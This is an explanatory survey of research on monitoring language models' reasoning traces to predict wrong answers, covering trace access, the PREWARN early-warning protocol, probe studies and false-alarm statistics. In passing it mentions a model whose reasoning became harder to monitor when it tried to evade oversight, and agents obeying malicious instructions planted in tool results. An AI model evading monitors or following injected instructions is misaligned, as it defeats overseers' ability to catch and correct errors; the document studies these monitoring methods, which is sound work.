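# Predicting Errors in Final Answers from Reasoning Traces

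## Reasoning traces, final answers and what a monitor sees

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it gives an answer. The current models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all do this, but they still make mistakes. Researchers have asked whether the trace can reveal a mistake before the answer appears. A monitor is a person or program that looks for signs of mistakes in the trace. It is useful to the extent that it catches mistakes that a check of the final answer would miss or catch too late.

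Language models produce text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. For each new token the model runs the whole text so far through a fixed series of layers, a computation that engineers call a forward pass. A reasoning model spends its first tokens on working and its last ones on the reply. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the developer guide to this feature of the company's Claude models, includes a small example: the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The model uses Euclid's algorithm, which divides repeatedly and carries the remainders forward:

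- 1071 = 2 × 462 + 147
- 462 = 3 × 147 + 21
- 147 = 7 × 21 + 0

The last nonzero remainder is 21, and the model then writes a reply to the user with that answer. The trace is ordinary text that the model writes into a scratchpad, as the software developer Armin Ronacher points out. In OpenAI's gpt-oss models, one special marker opens the trace and another opens the final answer, and a parser sends the two parts to different places.

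Writing the steps down also extends what the model can compute. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) argue that a single forward pass can't run longer on a harder problem, because its depth is fixed. A model that writes down a partial result can read it back on the next pass and build on it, for as many steps as the problem needs. They cite a theorem by Merrill and Sabharwal about transformers, the architecture behind most language models. The theorem is that an idealised transformer that may write t(n) tokens on an input of length n can simulate any Turing machine computation of t(n) steps. This concerns what a model could compute by writing a trace, and doesn't establish whether a particular answer depends on the steps in its trace.

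Since the text comes out in order, a monitor can read the first division above before the model writes the second. On hard problems, the monitor has a lot to read. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* gives a range from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. But some OpenAI models write visible text before and between stretches of reasoning, and models that use tools reason between tool calls, so an agent may already have edited files by the time its final answer arrives. A model may also settle on an answer internally before writing it. An alarm can come well before the written answer but after the first wrong step, so anyone who reports a lead time has to say which event it is measured to.

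### Checking answers with and without a reference

The alternative to reading the trace is output-only evaluation, which means judging the model by its final answer or action alone. On a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems, the evaluator compares the model's answer with a reference answer. In deployment there is usually no reference answer, because the user asked a question they didn't know the answer to.

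When a reliable reference answer is available, comparing the final answer with it settles whether the final answer is right, and no trace can improve on that. The trace might still let an operator stop a failing run early, or show where it went wrong. Nwadike and colleagues are mainly interested in how the model reached its answer. In one question from MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, the model must name the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. A model that has seen the phrase "appeal to ignorance" can answer from memory. If test problems have leaked into the training data, a model may also answer a mathematics question from memory, and its accuracy score will be the same as if it had worked the problem out. This is a good argument for reading traces to understand a model's abilities, but a weaker one for reading them only to find out whether the next answer is wrong,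 because a memorised right answer is still right.

Giving a monitor the correct answer can also inflate its score. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave factual questions to DeepSeek-14B, a model with public weights, and added a false note that an expert endorsed one of the wrong options. A second model, GPT-5.4, acted as the monitor. It received the question, the trace, the final answer and the correct answer, and had to identify the cases where the note had changed DeepSeek-14B's answer. It got all 22 right. A simple rule based only on the final answer did equally well, because every changed case ended in the endorsed option and every control case in the correct one. The test therefore gives no evidence that the trace helped.

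Without a reference, the evaluator has to judge the answer on its merits, which is much harder for some tasks than others. The answer 21 is easy to check without the trace. It goes into 1071 exactly 51 times and into 462 exactly 22 times, and 51 and 22 share no factor greater than 1, so no larger common divisor exists. A one-line verdict on whether a piece of code contains an exploitable security hole is much harder to check, but the trace at least contains an argument that someone can examine. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that monitors that see only a model's actions and outputs do far worse than monitors that read the trace, though this finding is about monitoring in general, not wrong answers specifically.

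So the case for traces is strongest where answers are hard to check and no reference answer exists. Researchers still need reference answers or expert labels to score a monitor afterwards, and how to interpret their results depends on whether the monitor itself had access to them.

### What a monitor can read

A monitor can read the text of the trace, including its claims, calculations, hedges and changes of approach. It can also use token probabilities, which the model assigns at each position to every token it might write next. A low probability for the token it wrote, or probability spread over many alternatives, may indicate uncertainty that the text doesn't express. A monitor can also use activations, the numbers that the model's layers compute on each forward pass. Researchers usually read these with a probe, a small classifier trained to detect a particular property from them.

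Access to a model's activations doesn't guarantee more information than its text provides. Li and colleagues averaged DeepSeek-14B's activations over the first 256 tokens of its reasoning about code security. They trained probes on these averages to detect whether the trace contained particular steps, such as identifying a vulnerability. The probes scored between 0.84 and 0.98, where 0.5 is chance, but classifiers that saw only the text of the same passages did about as well. The labels recorded only whether a step was present, not whether it was correct.

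Who can read what depends on who runs the model. The developer has access to everything. So does anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines, since the weights are there to download. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* covers one such case, and in it the company notes that its hosted models don't offer the raw trace. Customers who reach a model through a company's API (the interface that lets other software call it) get whatever the company decides to send:

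- DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* returns the chain of thought in a field next to the answer, and Mistral returns a full block of thinking ahead of it.
- Google offers summaries of Gemini's raw thoughts.
- Anthropic sends a summary or an empty field, and never the raw trace. The empty field is the default on its recent models.
- OpenAI keeps the raw reasoning of its hosted models private and offers optional summaries. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* adds that token probabilities are unavailable too whenever the model reasons.

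Summaries are a problem for anyone trying to predict errors. At Anthropic, a different model writes them, and the company says they preserve the key ideas. Li and colleagues worry that a summary may drop hedging, backtracking and self-correction, and may make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. Both could be true, since a summary of the Euclid example could keep all three divisions but drop a "wait, that can't be right" between them, and that remark may be what the monitor needed. Li and colleagues didn't test for this loss, but because it is possible, results on full traces can't be assumed to hold for summaries.

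Outsiders who want activations therefore have to study open-weight models, and the companies that built the leading closed models do most of the monitoring of those models' full traces. OpenAI, for example, monitors GPT-6 Astra for misalignment, but it does so asynchronously, so an alert may arrive after the answer.

### Validity, faithfulness, predictiveness and usefulness

A trace can be "good" in at least four ways, and even in the arithmetic of the Euclid example, it can be good in some of these ways but not others.

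A trace is *valid* if its steps are correct and support its conclusion. Nwadike and colleagues want this checked mechanically wherever possible, such as by redoing the arithmetic or running a proof checker. The three divisions above pass. Suppose the model writes them and reaches 21, but then gives 12 as its final answer because it copied that number from a similar problem in the prompt. The trace is still valid, but the answer didn't come from it and it contains no sign of the coming error, so a monitor that checks each step will miss the error.

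A trace is *faithful* if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Nwadike and colleagues suggest a test: change a step that ought to matter and see whether the answer changes as it should. Suppose that a model slips on the second line and writes 462 = 3 × 147 + 42, where the remainder should be 21. It carries on with the wrong number:

- 147 = 3 × 42 + 21
- 42 = 2 × 21 + 0

The answer is still 21. If the model really computed with these numbers, the trace is faithful but invalid. The false step doesn't predict a wrong answer here, so a monitor that flags every false step raises a false alarm.

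A feature of reasoning traces is *predictive* if it correlates with errors in final answers across many runs. If a model writes "wait" more often in runs that end in a wrong answer, the word predicts failure for that model, even if the steps around it are false and had no influence on the answer. A monitor that receives only summaries without the word can't use it.

The usefulness of a trace also depends on the monitor. Li and colleagues had a jury of three OpenAI models grade security analyses by DeepSeek-14B as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury had the code, the trace, the final answer and the reference answer. It matched the human labels 42% of the time, less than the 53% it would have matched by labelling every analysis "correct". Across analyses by three different models, the jury labelled only 4 of the 34 incorrect analyses as "incorrect".

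In one case DeepSeek-14B claimed that null characters inside a string would make the program reserve too little memory and so cause an overflow. The jury accepted this claim, but it's wrong because the function that measures the string and the functions that copy it all stop at the same null character. A human expert with exactly the same materials as the jury rejected the analysis. Overall, the expert's labels agreed moderately with the original human labels, while the jury's labels agreed slightly with either set. Li and colleagues accept that better monitors may well close this gap between the jury and the expert. Newer models may also widen it, since TNW (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's when the model tried to evade oversight.

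A trace can be useful even without the other three properties. For example, a trace might begin "use the Euclidean algorithm", get the divisions wrong and end with a number that the model had memorised. The model's right and wrong runs might also look alike, so that the wording doesn't predict failure. The trace could still remind a reader of the algorithm, and the reader could then do the divisions correctly and find that the final answer is wrong.

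### Measuring how well a monitor does

Most monitors give each trace a score, where a higher score is meant to indicate a higher chance of failure. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen success, with ties counting half. For example, if two failures score 0.9 and 0.4 and two successes score 0.6 and 0.1, the failure scores higher in three of the four possible failure-success pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A monitor that scores at random gets about 0.5, and a perfect monitor gets 1.

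The monitor raises an alarm when a score exceeds a chosen threshold. Recall is the share of failures it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of successes it flags. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct.

Suppose a model produces 1,000 solutions, of which 100 are wrong, and a monitor has 80% recall and a 20% false-alarm rate.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong solutions | 80 | 20 | 100 |
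| Right solutions | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Total | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

The monitor raises 260 alarms and 80 of them are right, a precision of about 31%. More than two thirds of its alarms are false, even though it handles four in five failures and four in five successes correctly. The reason is that successes are nine times as common, so a modest error rate on them produces a large pile of false alarms. With p for the share of solutions that are wrong, r for recall and f for the false-alarm rate:

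precision = p·r / (p·r + (1 − p)·f)

With the same recall and false-alarm rate, the monitor's precision would be 80% if half the solutions were wrong, but below 4% if one in a hundred were wrong. AUROC doesn't depend on the share of wrong solutions either, so a high AUROC on a benchmark full of hard problems is a poor guide to how many alarms will be right when the model rarely fails.

Plain accuracy can also mislead, because it can favor a monitor that catches no failures. The monitor in the table classifies 800 of the 1,000 solutions correctly, while one that never raised an alarm would classify 900 correctly. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the share of failures caught and the share of successes left unflagged. It is 80% for the monitor in the table and 50% for the one that never raises an alarm.

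Whether 31% precision is good enough depends on what happens after an alarm. If each alarm sends the solution to a human reviewer, the reviewer finds 80 errors in 260 solutions, compared with about 26 in a random sample of that size. If each alarm aborts the run, the operator loses 180 correct answers to stop 80 wrong ones.

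## How early warning is defined and tested

The value of an alarm also depends on when it comes. Suppose a model solves a word problem in ten steps. In step 4 it multiplies 12 by 15 and writes 170 instead of 180. Steps 5 to 9 carry the wrong number forward, and step 10 gives a wrong final answer. A monitor reads each step as the model writes it and raises an alarm at step 6.

This alarm comes two steps after the error in step 4, so the monitor didn't predict the error. But the answer is still four steps away, so an operator could stop the run before the wrong answer reaches the user.

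### What a claim of early warning has to specify

A monitor can predict either a wrong final answer or the error that leads to it. Song, Li and Liu (2026), in *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability*, estimate the probability that a trace will end in a correct answer, given only the part written so far. They treat finding the first wrong step as a separate problem that would need its own labels. Their labels come from final answers, so by default every prefix of a trace that ends in a wrong answer is labeled as failing. In the example, this includes steps 1 to 3, which contain no mistake. A monitor trained on such labels may predict wrong answers well, but its score doesn't show where the error is.

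If the event is the error itself, someone has to establish when it began without relying on the monitor. Sometimes the onset is known only to lie within a range, which is how *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) treats it for hospital warning systems. If graders agreed only that the error in the example lay in steps 3 to 5, an alarm at step 4 might have come before or after it, and only an alarm at step 1 or 2 would clearly be early. A failure may also have several moments worth dating. *Failure as a Process* (2026) dates three in the runs of failed coding agents: the decisive error, the point when recovery became impossible, and the first visible sign.

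Lead time also depends on how it is measured. *The Tell-Tale Trace* (Sourav and Balwani, 2026) counts sentences from the first flag to the final answer, and by a count of that kind the alarm at step 6 is early. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measures from the end of an agent's run. Its monitor estimates the chance that the run will end in failure within a chosen number of further steps. With a limit of three steps, the correct forecast at step 6 of the example is still "no", because the run ends four steps later; with no limit, it is "yes" from the start. Neither forecast depends on where the error is. The choice of measure also matters in practice. Two older methods that Huang and colleagues tested caught most failed runs on three of four agent benchmarks, but only just before the runs ended.

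Researchers have to fix the threshold before the test, because choosing it after seeing the trace would let them report almost any lead time. If the monitor's scores for the first six steps are 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.45 and 0.70, a threshold of 0.6 triggers the alarm at step 6, while a threshold of 0.15 triggers it at step 3, one step before the error. A low threshold also causes more false alarms on sound traces, so the false-alarm rate should be reported with the lead time. When Song and colleagues set thresholds on separate calibration traces for RIMO-N, a set of olympiad problems, their monitors saved about half of the computation used on incorrect traces but also flagged 45% to 51% of the correct ones.

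Finally, the monitor may use only the prefix, which at step 6 means the question and steps 1 to 6. Even if the solution will have ten steps, a live monitor can't use the fact that it is 60% complete, because the total isn't known yet. Researchers still often report scores at fixed fractions of a finished trace, which is a reasonable way to see when a signal appears. On the hardest problems in MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, one of Song and colleagues' monitors had an AUROC of 0.50 after 5% of the trace, 0.59 after 25% and 0.79 at the end.

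Information about the outcome can leak into a prefix in less obvious ways. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) describes a leak in an earlier version of the same study. The test used GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and cut each solution where the model gave its final answer, or earlier if the reference number had already appeared. The cut was meant to hide the answer, but the reference number also decided whether the answer counted as correct, so where the text stopped depended on the label that the probe had to predict. Song and colleagues also keep all traces of a question on the same side of the split between training and test data, so that a monitor can't do well by recognising questions from its training.

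### The PREWARN protocol

*Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori et al., 2026) turns most of these requirements into a test procedure called PREWARN, which applies to any failure with a marked onset. The monitor gives each token position *t* a score between 0 and 1, using only what is available when the model writes that token, and flags the position if the score is at or above a threshold τ. For a response *r*, the onset is o(r), and the first alarm, α_r, is the first flagged position, or infinity if the monitor flags nothing.

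The first step is to calibrate the threshold on validation data. The evaluator chooses an error budget β, which in their case study is the largest share of healthy responses that may raise an alarm. With H for the set of healthy validation responses and vertical bars for the size of a set, the threshold is:

τ*(β) = min { τ : |{ r ∈ H : α_r < ∞ }| ≤ β|H| }

The alarm threshold is the lowest one that keeps the monitor within its false-alarm budget. With 200 healthy responses and a budget of 5%, at most ten of them may contain any flagged tokens. Lower thresholds give earlier alarms, so the lowest one allowed gives the monitor its best chance to warn. For harmful content, where a miss may be worse than a false alarm, De Negri and colleagues suggest using the budget to limit the share of failures missed.

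The second step is to run the monitor on the test responses with that threshold unchanged. The third is to score its alarms on three tasks:

- *Response classification* is deciding whether the finished response contains the failure. The usual measure is AUROC, with each response represented by its highest token score.
- *Failure detection* is deciding whether the failure is under way, that is, whether t ≥ o(r). The measures are the share of failing responses that raise any alarm and the share of positions from the onset onward that the monitor flags.
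- *Early warning* is deciding whether the failure is about to begin, that is, whether o(r) − W ≤ t < o(r), where W is the length of a warning window. De Negri and colleagues use 256 tokens. Warning coverage is the share of positions in this window that the monitor flags. The early-warning rate is the share of first alarms on failing responses that come before the onset.

The lead is the median of α_r − o(r) over the failing responses with an alarm, so a negative lead means the alarm typically came before the onset. Counted in steps instead of tokens, the alarm in the ten-step example has a lead of 6 − 4 = +2. If the monitor flags every step after that, it flags five of the seven steps from the onset onward (71%) and neither of the two steps just before the onset. It has classified the solution correctly and detected the error, but it has given no early warning.

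AUROC doesn't measure whether an alarm comes before the onset, because it ignores where in a response the highest score falls. De Negri and colleagues showed this by changing the scores of three probes in two ways that gave the same AUROC. When they kept only the highest score in each response, the first alarm preceded the onset in 1% to 2% of cases. When they shuffled each response's scores at random, the first alarm preceded the onset in 95% to 96% of cases.

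Hospitals have had the same problem. De Negri and colleagues cite a 2024 evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model by Kamran and colleagues. The model's AUROC was 0.87 over all predictions, 0.62 on those made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.47 on those made before clinicians had ordered a first test or treatment. The model's predictions seem to have depended partly on the clinicians' suspicions.

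### Repetition loops in three models

De Negri and colleagues applied PREWARN to repetition loops, in which a model repeats a pattern until it runs out of tokens. They used three open-weight models (Apertus-8B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct) and sampled ten responses to each of 3,630 prompts, with a limit of 4,096 tokens per response. Claude Sonnet 5 labelled the responses that reached the limit and marked where each loop began, and human reviewers checked every such label in the test data. The monitors were linear probes, trained to fire from 256 tokens before a loop began. "Frozen" probes use the model's activations unchanged. "Adapted" probes add small trained weights to the layers below, which requires a second pass through those layers.

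On Apertus, the frozen probe's AUROC stayed above 0.96 at every layer, but its warning coverage was seven times higher at the best layer than at the worst.

An even simpler monitor flagged only the last token of any response that reached the 4,096-token limit. Its AUROC was nearly perfect because every loop reaches the limit by definition and few healthy responses do. But it can never give early warning, because it flags a loop only after the loop has used up all the remaining tokens.

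| 5% false-alarm budget | Apertus | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, length-only rule | 0.9990 | 0.9988 | 0.9995 |
| AUROC, frozen probe | 0.9994 | 0.9986 | 0.9916 |
| First alarms before the onset, frozen probe | 66% | 59% | 26% |
| First alarms before the onset, random alarms | 25% | 34% | 17% |
| Median first alarm, length-only rule | 3,276 tokens after | 2,958 tokens after | 3,688 tokens after |
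| Median first alarm, frozen probe | 172 tokens before | 137 tokens before | 108 tokens after |

Across the frozen and adapted probes, the median first alarm came 137 to 232 tokens before the onset on Apertus and Llama, and 44 to 108 tokens after it on Mistral. Adaptation more than doubled warning coverage, but many of the extra flags fell long before the loop and in responses that already had an early alarm, so the share of first alarms before the onset rose only a little. De Negri and colleagues also tried simple formulas that measured repetition in the text or the model's confidence in its next token. None warned much more often than random alarms, probably because text doesn't look repetitive until the first cycle is complete.

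The probes do warn early on Apertus and Llama, but this depends on a fairly generous budget. With a budget of 1%, the median alarm came after the onset on all three models. On prompts from two sources that the probes had never seen, the frozen probes gave early alarms on only 20% of Llama's loops and 12% of Mistral's. About 3.2% of Apertus's test responses looped, and the frozen probe caught all of them while flagging 5.6% of the healthy ones. By the precision formula in the previous section, only about 37% of its alarms were correct.

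Repetition loops differ from logical errors in ways that limit what the study shows. A loop has a definite first token, lasts by definition until the response is cut off, and can be recognised by a reader who doesn't know the subject. A false step may take an expert to find, the model may correct it two lines later, and the solution may be no longer than a sound one. The three models also aren't reasoning models. The study is strong evidence that a probe can have a high AUROC even when its warnings come at useless times, which should concern anyone who evaluates monitors of reasoning. It is much weaker evidence that a probe could predict an error like the one in step 4 before it happens.

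Even for loops, the result depends on where the onset is placed. De Negri and colleagues place it at the first token of the first cycle, before the repetition is visible, and note that a later convention would make every alarm look earlier. In the ten-step example, a grader might date the failure from step 7, where the wrong number first produces an absurd result. The alarm at step 6 would then count as a warning one step ahead, even though the monitor's output was the same. The reviewers checked 139 onsets in the Apertus labels and found that Claude had accidentally placed ten of them 380 to 1,250 tokens too late. Correcting the labels lowered the probes' warning coverage.

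### Rival explanations and their controls

Even if a monitor raises its alarms in time, using a threshold fixed beforehand, it might be responding to something other than the quality of the reasoning.

Hard questions get more wrong answers, so a monitor could do well by recognising them and ignoring the trace. Comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question controls for this. Kirin made this comparison with Ouro-RLTT, a small model that runs its layers four times for each token, on synthetic logic questions. Across questions, a probe on the first 48 tokens of reasoning had an AUROC of 0.683. A baseline that combined token probabilities with six facts about each question, such as its length and the depth of the proof, had 0.681. One of the six facts was the correct option, which no monitor would have in deployment. Given a right and a wrong answer to the same question, the probe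 scored the right one higher 74% of the time, compared with 52% for the baseline.

So the probe had detected more than difficulty, though perhaps not flawed logic. In most of these pairs the wrong answer came sooner than the right one, and the probe did well only on those pairs, so it may have been detecting how early the answer came. On GSM8K the same comparison gave 53%, which is indistinguishable from chance.

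Trace length can also be a strong predictor of errors. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found that response length alone predicted correctness on MATH-500, with AUROCs from 0.838 to 0.929 across eight models. Other signals can be predictive only because they correlate with length. Counting words such as "maybe" and "wait" in Qwen3-8B's responses gave an AUROC of 0.807, but after Althoubi removed the part of the count that length could explain, the AUROC fell to 0.474, slightly worse than chance. Althoubi recommends reporting a length-only baseline beside every new signal, or removing the effect of length first. For a live monitor, the fair baseline is the number of tokens so far, since the final length isn't known yet.

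Some signals outperform simple baselines on one benchmark but not on another. Song and colleagues compared markers in the wording of a trace with baselines that used length and simple scores. The markers' AUROC was 0.110 higher than the baselines' on the hardest MATH-500 problems, but very slightly lower on problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition.

A monitor can also appear skilled because of the base rate of failure, as with the one in the previous section that never raised an alarm. On Apertus, such a monitor would be right about 97% of the time, and the simplest control is to report that figure next to the tested monitor's accuracy. The base rate can also change within a trace, since only hard questions may remain at later positions, as *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) notes. A probe could then do well by detecting its position in the trace.

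*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) includes a control for position in the chain of thought. Its probes predict whether transplanting an internal state from the chain will recover the answer, which works more often for states from early in the chain. The control trains a second probe on success labels shuffled among states at the same position. Shuffling preserves each position's success rate, so the second probe can learn the rates but not which individual states succeed. The real probes beat their controls by an average of 0.284 in AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, so their predictions didn't rely on position alone.

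A prefix may also already contain the answer. If step 5 of the example had said "so the total must be 170", an alarm at step 6 could come from checking that answer instead of forecasting a later one. Kirin's earlier test on the logic questions read everything before the final-answer line, and an audit found that 56% of the responses had stated the correct conclusion by then. To avoid this problem, a test can cut the trace earlier and keep only prefixes that state no answer. Kirin did this by cutting at 48 tokens and using an automatic detector to find stated answers. The detector missed 15 of them because it did not recognize one format, but the probe kept its advantage over token probabilities when they were excluded.

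The last baseline is a random alarm. If a ten-step solution goes wrong at step 4, an alarm equally likely to fall on any step will come before the error 30% of the time. A monitor whose alarms precede the error 30% of the time on such solutions has therefore shown no ability to warn. De Negri and colleagues included this baseline in PREWARN by giving every token the same small probability of being flagged, chosen to match the monitor's false-alarm budget. These random alarms preceded the onset in 17% to 34% of the loops they flagged, depending on where each model's loops tended to begin.

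### How false alarms accumulate

A monitor that checks a trace at every step has a new chance to raise a false alarm each time. If the chance is *p* at each of *n* steps, and the steps are independent, the share of sound traces with at least one false alarm is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A 2% chance of a false alarm at each step would flag about 18% of sound solutions over the ten steps of the example, and about 45% over 30 steps. To keep the total at 5% over 30 steps, the chance per step would have to be about 0.17%. It would have to be even lower per check if every token were checked. In the loop study, random alarms reached a 5% limit by flagging about one token in ten thousand.

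False alarms at different steps aren't independent, because a monitor that wrongly flags a sound argument at one step may well flag it again at the next. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives bounds that don't assume independence. If the chance of a false alarm is *p* at each of *n* steps, the share of sound traces flagged is at least *p* and at most *np* (or 1 if *np* exceeds 1). With a 2% chance at each of 30 steps, the share could be anywhere from 2% to 60%. An operator therefore can't work out from the per-step rate how many sound runs the monitor will interrupt.

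The remedy is to set the threshold on whole traces. PREWARN does this by counting each healthy response once, no matter how many of its tokens the monitor flags. Gao argues that the right unit may be larger than a single trace. If an agent retries a task ten times and a person reviews the task after any alarm, the monitor has ten chances to raise a false alarm.

Besides counting in the right unit, a test needs a threshold that carries over to new data. Gao tested whether monitors could predict when an agent that had read malicious instructions planted in its tool results would obey them. Each case had ten attempts. One monitor had an AUROC of 0.922, but with a threshold set for 5% false alarms it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. Two others, with thresholds set for 10% false alarms, had rates of 18.7% and 20.0% on new cases. Gao considers this test too small to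 be conclusive because it fell short of the 40 unsafe cases required in advance. In the loop study, thresholds carried over well to new prompts from the same sources, with false-alarm rates of 4.5% to 5.6% against a target of 5%.

Part of the difficulty is that calibration needs a lot of data. Gao calculates that setting any threshold with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is at most 5% requires at least 59 independent sound cases. One of Gao's four test settings had only 23, so the procedure set no threshold there.

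De Negri and colleagues tested a rule that raises an alarm only after a run of 16 or 64 flagged tokens, so that isolated mistakes don't count. The rule let them lower the threshold within the same budget, but the monitor then had to wait for the run to finish, and the first alarms came no earlier.

Sequential tests deal with repeated checking more directly. *E-valuator* (2025) uses one to keep the false-alarm rate of an agent's monitor within a limit over a whole run. It also explains why calibrated scores don't guarantee this. Even if 80% of the runs that score 0.8 at a given step succeed, that doesn't limit how many successful runs fall below the alarm threshold at some point.

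*CURA* (2026) describes a monitor for agents that operate a computer. One version keeps a running stake, like a gambler's. The stake starts at 1, and at each step the monitor bets against the hypothesis that the run is behaving like a success. If the hypothesis is true, the bets don't make money on average, and by Ville's inequality the chance of the stake ever reaching 1/α is at most α. To limit the chance of a false alarm to 10%, the monitor raises an alarm when the stake reaches 10, and it can check after every step without exceeding that limit. In tests it flagged 9.7% of successful runs. It raised alarms earlier than *CURA*'s main method, which uses a fixed threshold, but caught fewer of the failures.

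## Warning signs in the wording of traces

A monitor that reads only the text of a trace could check whether each step is true, or it could look only at how the reasoning is organized, such as how often the model checks its work or abandons an approach. If wrong answers tend to follow a recognizable pattern, the second kind of monitor could work without understanding the subject, and even when the trace isn't faithful. Sourav and Balwani tested this idea on logic problems.

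### Turning a trace into a sequence of roles

The problems come from Boolean satisfiability. A formula contains variables that can each be true or false, and it groups them into clauses. A clause joins variables or their negations with "or", and the formula joins its clauses with "and". The formula is satisfiable if some assignment of truth values makes every clause true. This one has two clauses:

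(A or B) and (not A or B)

Setting B to true satisfies both clauses, so the formula is satisfiable. The formula "(A) and (not A)" is unsatisfiable because one of its clauses is false whichever value A takes.

A model can show that a formula is satisfiable by giving one assignment that works, but it has to rule out every assignment to show that a formula is unsatisfiable. Sourav and Balwani used an external solver to establish the right answers. They counted "satisfiable" as correct only if the model's assignment passed the solver's check. For "unsatisfiable", they checked the verdict but not the model's argument for it.

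The experiment tested five open-weight models on each formula with three prompts: a plain one, one that mentioned an overseer who would check whether the reasoning looked careful, and one that stressed being methodical. Three of the models, Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B and OLMo2-13B, write out steps because the prompt tells them to and aren't reasoning models in the strict sense. All the early-warning figures below come from these three.

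A set of fixed text patterns then gave each sentence in a trace one of six roles: planning, assignment of truth values, verification of clauses, backtracking, finalization or other. Suppose a trace has eight sentences with these roles:

planning → assignment → verification → verification → backtracking → assignment → verification → finalization

A transition matrix records which roles tend to follow which. Its entry for roles *i* and *j* is:

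P_ij = (times that role *j* follows role *i*) / (times that any role follows role *i*)

In the example, verification follows assignment both times, so that entry is 1. Verification leads once to more verification, once to backtracking and once to finalization, so each of those entries is 1/3. Sourav and Balwani computed several features from the roles and transitions:

- Verification density is the share of sentences that check clauses, which is 3/8 in the example. The other roles have densities too.
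- Cycle rate is how often the trace returns to a recent pattern of roles.
- Transition entropy is how varied the next role is.
- Finalization timing is how far through the trace the model starts to give its answer.

None of these depends on whether any sentence is true.

Sourav and Balwani also needed formulas that a model would sometimes get right and sometimes get wrong, so they chose difficulty levels separately for each model, keeping those where it got between 30% and 90% of answers right. They describe these limits as ad hoc. Llama3-70B stayed within them at four of the five levels. Qwen3-14B was above 90% at every level, so it produced many correct traces but few wrong ones.

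### What distinguishes the wrong traces

The main comparison covers 105 cases where Llama3-8B was wrong and Qwen3-14B was right on the same formula with the same prompt. The wrong traces were shorter, had a larger share of sentences devoted to checking, and moved between roles in less varied ways. The answer began 77% of the way through the wrong traces, compared with 90% for the correct ones, although both covered about the same number of clauses. Sourav and Balwani call this pattern "premature verification collapse".

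But this comparison is also between two models with different writing styles. The supplement has a better-controlled comparison of 97 pairs, each with one wrong and one right answer from Llama3-8B to the same formula and prompt.

| Average | Llama3-8B wrong | Qwen3-14B right | Llama3-8B wrong (same-model pairs) | Llama3-8B right (same-model pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 40.1 | 60.0 | 40.7 | 41.1 |
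| Verification density | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Cycle rate | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Transition entropy | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Backtracking density | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Most of the pattern disappears within Llama3-8B, and the small remaining difference in verification is in the opposite direction. OLMo2-13B's wrong traces had less checking, less cycling and more varied transitions than its correct ones, which is the opposite of a collapse. Most of the large differences in the main comparison therefore seem to come from how the two models write. Sourav and Balwani accept that style may explain part of the gap and don't present the collapse as universal.

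Backtracking is the exception, because all three models backtracked at least about twice as often in wrong traces as in correct ones. But the absolute numbers are small. Llama3-8B averaged between one and two backtracking sentences in a wrong trace and a little under one in a correct trace, which gives a live monitor little evidence to use.

### How early the satisfiability warnings came

To test whether the features could give early warning, Sourav and Balwani recomputed them on growing portions of each trace and flagged the trace when a combined score crossed a threshold. They set the scale and threshold for each model using its correct traces on half of the formulas, then tested on the other half. They measured lead time from the flag to the start of the final answer.

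| Model | Wrong traces flagged before the answer | Median lead |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 80.2% | 23 sentences |
| OLMo2-13B | 78.2% | 17.5 sentences |
| Llama3-70B | 35.7% | 0 sentences |

The first two rows may be less impressive than they look, because Sourav and Balwani didn't mark where the first error occurred in each trace. A flag 23 sentences before the answer could still have come after the mistake that made the answer wrong.

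A lead time also means little without the false-alarm rate. The PREWARN test of De Negri and colleagues limits that rate in advance, but Sourav and Balwani don't report theirs in the main paper or the supplement. They acknowledge the gap and say that a deployable monitor would need false-positive rates, precision and a comparison with simple baselines such as length.

Other figures in the paper suggest that the false-alarm rate may have been high. The score's AUROC rose above chance only near the end of the trace for Llama3-8B and OLMo2-13B, and was weaker for Llama3-70B. Llama3-8B's wrong traces average about 40 sentences, and in the main comparison the answer began around sentence 31. A flag 23 sentences earlier would fall around sentence 8, about a fifth of the way through. If the score barely separated wrong traces from correct ones at that point, many correct traces had probably crossed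 the threshold too.

This estimate is rough because it combines averages and medians from different sets of traces. A score with an AUROC near 0.5 can also still separate the groups fairly well at one particular threshold. Sourav and Balwani derived their threshold from correct traces, so it may have been strict enough to prevent most false alarms, but they don't say what share of correct traces it was meant to leave unflagged. Their early warnings are unproven, and the false-alarm rate on the held-out formulas would show whether they work.

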